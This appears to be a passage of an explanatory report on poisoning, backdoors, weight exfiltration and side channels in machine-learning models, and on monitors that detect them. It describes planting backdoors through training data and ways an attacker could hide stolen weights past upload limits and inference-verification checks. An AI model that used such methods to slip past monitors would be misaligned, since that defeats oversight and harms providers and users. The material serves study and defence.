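|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

These limits hold even if the attacker steals the weights, sends a billion queries or invents a new attack ten years from now. Monitoring cannot guarantee this, because a monitor can only react to behaviour it detects and recognises.

This protection reduces accuracy. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average age of 1,000 patients aged between 0 and 100. Changing one patient's age can move the average by at most 0.1 years, so a standard method adds random noise with a typical size of 0.1 ÷ ε years. At ε = 1, the typical error is 0.1 years, which hardly anyone would notice. With only ten patients, the typical error at the same ε would be ten years.

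Neural networks face a similar problem. The usual method limits how much each record can affect every training step and then adds noise, which can hide patterns that occur in only a few records. Carlini and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a model may need to memorise some of its data to reach the best accuracy. The patent says that developers frequently avoid differential privacy because it is often costly and can make models significantly worse. Its inventors were proposing an alternative, but the trade-off is real. As with adversarial training, only someone who can train the model can use this protection.

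The guarantee also weakens when a record appears more than once. With δ at zero, *k* copies of a record multiply its ε by *k*, so eight copies at ε = 1 have no more protection than one copy at ε = 8. A passage that appears on thousands of web pages would get almost no protection unless the developer removed the duplicates first.

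## Does poisoned training data show in a model's behaviour?

Poisoned training data often doesn't show in a model's behaviour until someone sends an input containing the trigger. Ordinary tests detect poison that makes a model worse at everything, but a backdoor doesn't change the model's normal answers. In 2025, researchers planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents, and it worked about equally well in small and much larger models. Some outside tests catch backdoors that the tests' own inventors built. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test that relies on queries alone can find every backdoor.

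### Two places to plant material

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training collection. Later stages of training use more carefully chosen data, but some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. (A monitor's own reference data is exposed too, as with a copier whose queries get into the pool of "harmless" traffic.)

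Attackers can also plant data in a document store that the model consults after training. Typically, the system turns a user's question into an embedding, fetches the few passages whose embeddings are closest, and adds them to the prompt. A planted document takes effect as soon as the system fetches it, and stops having an effect when someone deletes it. A large store gives little protection, because a false page about refunds only has to rank above other pages about refunds.

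An outside monitor can at least read the passages that the system fetches. If a passage contains instructions (prompt injection), a filter may catch it. But a planted page might only say that customers have ten days to return a product, when the real limit is thirty. That page contains no instructions for a filter to find, so someone would have to notice that it contradicts the other pages, or that a stranger added it last week.

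### Why a backdoor is harder to notice than general damage

An attacker who mislabels training pictures at random makes the classifier less accurate, which its owner can measure, but a backdoor need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a small square on 600 pictures of handwritten digits, about 1% of the training data, and labelled them all "7". The resulting model classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a model trained without the poison. It also classified 99.86% of digits with the square as a 7.

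Watching the model in use doesn't help much either if the trigger is rare. Suppose one ordinary input in a billion happens to contain it. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten million queries is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1%

It would take about 690 million queries to have an even chance of the trigger appearing by accident. The attacker can use it at any time, so its first appearance may well be the attack itself. The monitor would still have to recognise that something was wrong with the answer, which is harder when the fault is one insecure line in a long program than when the answer is a page of gibberish.

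### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of training data that the attacker controls. If an attack's success depends on that share, an attacker must plant more text to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

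The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

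To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(each token | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. Perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

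The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues planted other behaviours. They took a half-trained open model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

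The study didn't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial assistant. The pretrained models had not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic describes the result as being about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that making a model of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish doesn't prove that the same number of documents could make a frontier model steal data.

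### Later experiments with agents

Two studies from 2026 fill in part of this gap. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to give a small agent a backdoor through fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more than 250 were needed. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. So the number needed does seem to stay nearly constant as the share changes, but it isn't 250 in every setting.

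Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in web text survives post-training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was a file path that contained a particular company's name and could occur naturally on that company's computers.

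| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. A model that produced the command in only 8% of attempts could score 92.7% if every prompt gave it the same chance. Still, an agent in daily use might encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

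The poison in the main experiment came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250-document study. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, though Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower rates. The two studies also aren't independent, because Rando and Carlini worked on both.

The results on clean inputs matter most for monitoring. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of harmless requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the test prompts. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. The file-path trigger adds another difficulty, because a tester at another company might never use such a path, while staff at the target company might use one every day.

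### How STRIP tests an input

A monitor that can't recognise the trigger can look for the trigger's effect instead. STRIP, a 2019 method for image classifiers, relies on the fact that a trigger that works on any picture has to overpower whatever else the picture shows. It checks each incoming picture in five steps:

1. Make several copies of the picture. Gao and colleagues used 100 in their main tests.
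2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture from a trusted collection.
3. Ask the model for its class probabilities for each blend.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, and average the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a blend with probabilities *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it is:

*H* = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

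For example, suppose a classifier recognises three road signs, and a backdoor makes it see a speed limit whenever a certain sticker is present. STRIP blends a clean picture of a stop sign with two other pictures, then does the same with a stop sign that has the sticker:

| Picture | Stop | Speed limit | Give way | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, blend 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Clean, blend 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
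| With sticker, blend 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| With sticker, blend 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

A class with a probability of zero adds nothing to the sum. For the first row, the sum is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.20 × 2.32 = 1.49. The averages are 1.23 for the clean picture and 0.12 for the one with the sticker, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the predicted class varies between blends. A model that classified one blend as "stop" and the next as "give way", both with complete certainty, would score zero, the same as under a perfect trigger. The method works because blending two pictures usually makes the model's prediction uncertain.

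The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by measuring the entropies of clean pictures and assuming that they follow a bell curve. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean entropy was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 corresponded to 1% false alarms. In tests on five combinations of trigger and picture collection, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, at 1% false alarms. In one test, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

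STRIP is non-invasive, but it assumes that the trigger works on any picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work against triggers that affect only certain classes, such as aeroplanes but not ships. They also tested an adaptive attack, training the model to give random labels to blends of triggered pictures. This closed the entropy gap between clean and triggered pictures, but clean pictures then scored above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which would look suspicious. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoided this problem by matching the entropies of both clean and triggered pictures to their expected values. The trigger still worked 95.16% of the time.

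### Black-box tests for language models

A language model can answer with almost any text, so a monitor has no short list of classes to compare. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead track the probability of each token as the model writes. They found that a backdoored model gives the tokens of its planted text unusually high and steady probabilities. An ordinary answer might have token probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, while those of a planted answer stay near 0.99. Their monitor checks a sliding window of tokens and adds almost no delay.

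This monitor requires token probabilities, which providers often hide from customers. A model might also be steadily confident when it recites a famous poem. If a backdoor makes a model write different harmful code each time, the model may have no fixed text to be confident about.

Other tests examine a model before anyone uses it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. The conversation tends to drift towards the data used to fine-tune the model, and sometimes reaches a trigger. They tried 20 ordinary opening prompts on each of six backdoored models. The method exposed backdoors in five of the six models, whereas repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

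A single chain found a backdoor only 19.2% of the time. If every chain had this chance independently, 20 chains would find one 98.6% of the time, but the sixth model never produced one, so the chances clearly differ between models. When the test raised an alarm, it was right 92% of the time. These backdoors were also easy to detect, because they responded to particular words with openly malicious text. The method would be much less useful if the tester couldn't recognise the harmful output, or if the model would never write the trigger by itself.

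Hasan and Hossain also summarise three other tests:

| Test | How it works | Reported result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Tries each token as the start of a planted text and follows the likeliest continuation | Ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about 98% of the time, across 153 models | Needs output probabilities, and an attacker can train around it |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Has the model reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning fits the answer | Mostly caught over 80% of triggered inputs | Depends on how well the model reasons |
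| ICLScan | Shows the model a few examples of a new trigger and measures how readily it adopts it | Nearly perfect with 10 to 20 queries | The tester has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted |

Of these three, only Chain-of-Scrutiny checks individual inputs while a model is in use. The other two are closer to an inspection before purchase.

### A backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find

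Better tests might catch more backdoors, up to a limit that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker is the company that trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a firm to build a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly adds a backdoor, then sells customers instructions for slightly changing the requested amount to guarantee approval.

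The mechanism uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with a public key can check. In a toy version, the classifier reduces everything in an application except the last two digits of the amount to the number 4. The firm, whose secret key is 7, calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The customer puts the signature in the last two digits by asking for $20,016 instead of $20,000. The hidden check cubes 16 to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number for the rest of the application, so the classifier approves the loan.

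With numbers this small, a tester could try every ending, but real signatures are too long for that and include further protections against forgery. Without the key, it would take impractically long to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even for someone who had seen other customers' altered applications. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption.

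Someone who could read the model's code might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore construct a different backdoor for two simple kinds of network, which stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These backdoors need stronger assumptions, and they don't cover the large networks behind current chatbots.

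The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, by classifying several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and averaging the decisions. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless for honest applicants.

### A game about recognising the trigger

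A monitor that watches a model in use has an advantage over the bank's testers, because the attacker eventually has to submit a triggering input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* from an agreed class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
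3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to decide which it is.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look alike.

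Suppose the class consists of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the normal threshold is 50, and ε is 1%. To change the decision for the trigger, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, but can't move it by more than 1, so most random triggers won't work. The defender can raise an alarm if the input is within 1 of the normal threshold. This catches every valid backdoor and wrongly flags 2% of normal inputs, so the defender wins 99% of the time.

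An attacker can hide a backdoor more easily in a more complicated class of functions. The VC dimension *d* measures this complexity. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the income rules it is 1, because no threshold can approve the poorer of two people and reject the richer. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The defender learns many functions, each from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, and takes a vote among them on the input. A rare backdoor will usually be missing from the samples, so the vote gives the original function's answer, and a disagreement with the suspect function exposes the trigger.

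A rare trigger is therefore hard to find by testing, but its rarity helps a defender who already has the input. It helps less with a large neural network, whose VC dimension *d* can be enormous. If *d* were one billion, the guarantee would apply only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

Real defenders also have limited computing power, but Christiano and colleagues prove that they can still defend any class of functions that they can learn efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a much quicker method is to flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, since a leaf 20 questions deep receives only about one input in a million. Defenders can't efficiently protect the class of all reasonably sized circuits if one-way functions exist and programmers can scramble code thoroughly enough. An attacker can then hide the altered answer so that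 no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

### Why the two results are compatible

Goldwasser and colleagues study whether a defender can find a backdoor without having seen an input that triggers it. Christiano and colleagues study whether a defender who is given an input can tell if it is the trigger. They chose this problem partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that the first one could be impossible to solve.

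In the loan example, the bank's testers can't produce a valid signature, but a monitor receives one as soon as a customer applies for $20,016. The monitor could change the last two digits and resubmit the application. If the model no longer approved it, that would be grounds for suspicion, although the decision on an honest borderline application might change too, and a more careful attacker could make the trigger survive small alterations.

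The defender in the game also has a complete description of the model, which an outside monitor doesn't have. The voting method could in principle work from the model's answers alone, but nobody has a practical way to learn a new copy of a frontier model for every suspicious prompt.

Both results also allow the attacker to build or modify the model. Someone who only plants web pages has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't achieve the secrecy of a digital signature, because a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise any trigger that a model can learn from poisoned examples.

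Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The proof covers backdoors that depend only on how the attacker labels the examples. The defender also needs the model's weights and examples marked as triggering or harmless. A provider has its own model's weights, but it may have no triggering examples to learn from until after an attack if the trigger appears in one query in a billion.

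## What do hardware and network measurements reveal?

Measurements of the machines that run a model can reveal some attacks, but not yet very reliably. In a 2021 study, readings from a graphics processor identified some kinds of adversarial image over 90% of the time, but were little better than guessing for others. Network measurements are more useful against weight theft, because a limit on outgoing data can make stealing such a large file take months. But attackers can use similar measurements. In 2025, two Microsoft researchers inferred the topic of encrypted chatbot conversations from the size and timing of their packets.

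### Monitoring a graphics processor

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) tested whether a GPU behaves differently when it processes adversarial images. These images activate different neurons than ordinary images do, so the researchers expected them to change the GPU's workload slightly. Their monitor does not read the images or the model's activations.

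Any difference is likely to be small, because an ordinary image classifier does the same number of multiplications for every picture of a given size. But a chip's power use also depends a little on the numbers it multiplies, which may be why power draw was the most informative reading.

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool offered about 100 readings. Zoppi and Ceccarelli discarded those that were empty or never changed, including memory use, and kept 12. The tool updated the main readings about 33 times a second.

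The researchers trained four classifiers on each of three picture collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger colour photographs. They then attacked all 12 with up to 14 methods. A GPU warms from about 30°C to over 60°C in use, so a detector might learn to recognise a hot chip rather than an attack. To prevent this, they alternated ordinary and adversarial pictures in 15-second blocks and discarded the readings at the start and end of each block.

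Zoppi and Ceccarelli trained a neural network to distinguish readings taken during attacks from readings taken on ordinary pictures. Half of the readings came from ordinary pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With all the attacks mixed together, accuracy was above 70% for the MNIST classifiers and reached 81% for one of them. It was lower for the other image collections, at 67% and 65% for two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zoppi and Ceccarelli suspect that the attacks were harder to detect in these classifiers because they have more weights.

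Single attacks were easier to recognise. On MNIST, accuracy was above 80% in most cases and above 90% for some attacks. One attack was also detected with over 90% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, but in the worst cases accuracy fell below 60%. Accuracy was similar whether or not the attack had fooled the classifier, so a monitor like this could also detect failed attempts.

Even 90% accuracy would be too low for most services. If the detector's error rate were the same for harmless readings and attacks, one harmless reading in ten would raise an alarm, or about three a second. The test was also fairly easy, because the detector had trained on the same attacks. The researchers also shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets, so readings from one 15-second block could end up in both.

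The monitor was also too slow to isolate single pictures. Each reading covered several, so the monitor would miss a few adversarial pictures scattered among ordinary ones, or a single one prepared on a substitute model. Zoppi and Ceccarelli suggest that the monitor could still work when an attack lasts many frames, as when a car's camera films a road sign with a misleading sticker. A server for a language model usually processes several customers' requests together, which would make it even harder to link a reading to a single request.

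### Limiting how much data can leave

Someone who breaks into a provider's servers can copy the weights without querying the model, so query monitoring won't detect the theft. Unlike extraction through the API, this gives the thief the original model rather than an imitation. But the file is very large. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 2,000 gigabytes

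2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 200 days

A limit of 10 gigabytes a day on all outgoing data would therefore make the theft take more than six months, even if the thief used the entire allowance. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. They could work even against an attacker who completely controls the servers running the model, as long as the attacker can't change the limit. The defender only has to count outgoing bytes and doesn't need to recognise stolen data.

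The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes is 2.5 billion tokens, or 2.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular service may need far more. If it sent out a terabyte of text a day, its limit would have to be at least that high, and a thief who used all of it could take the model in two days. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a core assumption is that a model's normal output is of roughly the same scale as its weights.

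A thief could steal the model faster by compressing it first. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that compression designed for theft could shrink a model to as little as one-sixteenth of its size with little loss. At that ratio, the 2-terabyte file would be 125 gigabytes and take 12.5 days to leave at 10 gigabytes a day. To make the theft take 200 days again, the provider would have to cut the limit to 625 megabytes a day, enough for only about 156,000 of those answers.

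A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* therefore assumes perfect physical security, so the weights can leave only through the internet connection.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who controls the servers could also hide pieces of the weights in the answers sent to customers, so the total amount of data would look normal. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion estimated that hiding 128 bytes in each user session would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in about 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or in 5.5 months at a billion.

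A filter can flag text that is unusually hard to predict, but a careful attacker can make the altered answers read naturally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test that checks whether the model would have given that answer.

This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. The server uses a random number to choose each token according to the model's probabilities. A starting value called a seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choices.

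For example, suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.50, "blue" 0.30 and "green" 0.20, and the random number is 0.62. Numbers below 0.50 select "red", those from 0.50 to 0.80 select "blue", and the rest select "green", so the server should have sent "blue". If it sent "green", something may be wrong.

The proposed check has four steps:

1. A gateway outside the model servers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
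2. An isolated server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and compares the tokens the customer received with those the seed should have produced.
4. The security team investigates any large differences.

The check doesn't alter the model that customers use, but it requires a second copy of the weights, so only someone who has the weights can run it. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating one, because the trusted copy can process the complete answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

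The provider can also check a small sample of messages. A service that outputs a terabyte of text a day sends 500 million messages at 2 kilobytes each. If 1% of them contained hidden data, a sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 such messages.

### Why honest answers sometimes fail the check

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are, which slightly changes the model's probabilities.

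This rarely matters when the random number is 0.62. At 0.7999, a tiny change could turn "blue" into "green" on an honest server, so the check has to accept both tokens in such cases. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were this close.

An answer that passes can carry hidden data only where the check would accept more than one token. This gives an upper limit that applies to any method of hiding it:

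hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂(number of tokens the check accepts at each position)

An attacker can hide no data in a position with only one acceptable token, and at most one bit in a position with two. Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on answers to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the amount of data that could leak to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200.

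The false positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the main text gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate probably applies to each token. If so, and if errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher one.

The protection also depends on the attacker not controlling the checking server, altering the logs or predicting which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't send data out by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

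Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a serious weakness in the 2025 rule for rating tokens. The original proposal let providers decide how to combine these ratings, so the researchers chose to raise an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous" and simulated runs of 250 answers on four models. The rule raised an alarm on every honest run in one set of tests, but on none of the runs from an attacker who didn't know the seeds.

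The replacement method adds up evidence across answers and is designed to keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that honest traffic doesn't change. It caught all of those attackers, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seeds were harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none of them within 250 answers, even when they leaked about 0.03 bits per token.

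At that rate, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service that sent out a terabyte of text a day would need almost six years to produce them, or about four and a half months if the thief first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, so the check is much better at slowing the theft of a large model than at protecting small secrets stored on the same servers.

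### Recovering a network's design from a power cable

Attackers can also learn from a machine's power use through a side-channel attack, which uses information that a system gives off by accident. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 sensor by a GPU's power cable to measure the cable's magnetic field. A neural network runs one layer after another, and each kind of layer affects the power draw differently. They could recover the network's sequence of layers and detailed settings from this pattern, without access to the model.

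An attacker who learns the design still can't run the model without the weights, but the design could help them train a closer copy, or a better substitute on which to prepare adversarial examples. In an earlier experiment, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (*CSI Neural Network*, 2018) also recovered the weights of a simple type of network from measurements such as power use and electromagnetic radiation.

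Attackers need access to the hardware or must be near it, which is easier when the model runs on a camera or phone than in a guarded data centre. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that even counting a network's layers is harder on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

### Inferring topics from encrypted conversations

An attacker can watch network traffic without being near the machine. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length, because it adds the same number of bytes to every piece. If that number were 100, packets of 103, 107 and 102 bytes would reveal pieces of 3, 7 and 2 bytes.

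*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals what a conversation is about. The attacker, who can record the traffic but not decrypt it, could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

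McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by combining the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that were right. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or say above 98%, but their detailed results show only 13 models reaching 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes alone were enough for most models.

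In practice, few conversations would be about the topic an eavesdropper wanted to find, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could find 20% of the targets without any false alarms.

That projection is uncertain because it extrapolates from a much smaller test. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had raised an alarm, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce 2.6 false alarms and an average of 0.2 correct ones, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The researchers also advise caution, although they note that a real attacker could collect more training data or watch the same person for longer. They tested only one topic, with a single question per conversation.

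An eavesdropper who only records traffic sends the provider nothing, so the provider can't detect the attack in its logs. It can only make the traffic less revealing. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to do this on GPT-4o mini, which stayed unusually easy to attack:

| Change | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
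| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Dummy packets typically double or triple the traffic. Random text lowered the score by less than five points, but the researchers think it probably makes current versions of the attack impractical.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. The 28 models were tested before these fixes.

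Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that recovered more than 25 tokens a second of confidential text from a data store used to speed up a model's answers. The researchers suggested padding the packets and sending tokens in groups as defences.

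## What can a provider do once it suspects an attack?

A provider can ask for identification, slow the account down, charge more, return less information, alter its answers, refuse requests or close the account. Most of these measures hinder a careless copier much more than a well-prepared one. In one experiment, computational puzzles made a copier who queried the model with unsuitable pictures wait almost 300 times as long, but one who used realistic pictures waited only 14% longer. The most disputed response is to give a suspect worse answers without saying so. US agencies recommended this in September 2026, three months after Anthropic apologised for doing it.

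### From identity checks to bans

| Response | What it costs an attacker | What it costs an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more identification | A false or borrowed identity for each account | A few minutes and some privacy, or the whole service for someone without the right documents |
| Slow the account | More time, or more accounts | Delays, which can make a product built on the model unusable |
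| Charge more | A higher bill | The same higher bill |
| Return less | Poorer training data | Reasoning or confidence values that the customer may need |
| Alter the answers | Money and computing power spent on bad data | Mistakes in their work, possibly without knowing why |
| Refuse requests | Rewording, or a switch to another account | The answer, though the customer knows it is missing |
| Ban the account | A new account | The service, and anything that depends on it |

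The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, the detector flagged 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. A five-minute identity check would take those customers about 83 hours in total, while a ban would cut off all 1,000.

Limiting how fast each account can send requests does little against a network of accounts like those that targeted Claude. Even at 100 requests a day each, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million answers in a week. Identity checks may work better because the attacker has to pass one for every account. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists stronger verification among the US agencies' recommendations. Anthropic already uses bans and extra charges.

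### Making the client solve a puzzle

A provider could also slow down only the customers whose queries reveal the most about the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making their computers solve puzzles before they receive an answer.

The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with *k* zeros in binary. Hashes look random, so the computer can only guess endings until one works. It needs 2^*k* guesses on average, which is about 1,000 for ten zeros and a million for twenty. The server needs only one calculation to check the solution.

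To set *k*, the provider estimates how much each answer reveals. It trains up to 250 small models on parts of its training data and has them vote on every query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any one part of the data. If they are divided, it reveals more. The estimate uses the chance that random noise added to the vote counts would change the winner. For two classes with *n*₁ and *n*₂ votes and noise of standard deviation σ, that chance is:

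½ erfc((*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2σ)

The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as the number in brackets grows. With σ = 10, a vote of 240 to 10 has practically no chance of changing, and a vote of 130 to 120 has a 24% chance. The server adds up the costs for each account and compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

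These were the results for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Who sent the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Copier with real digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
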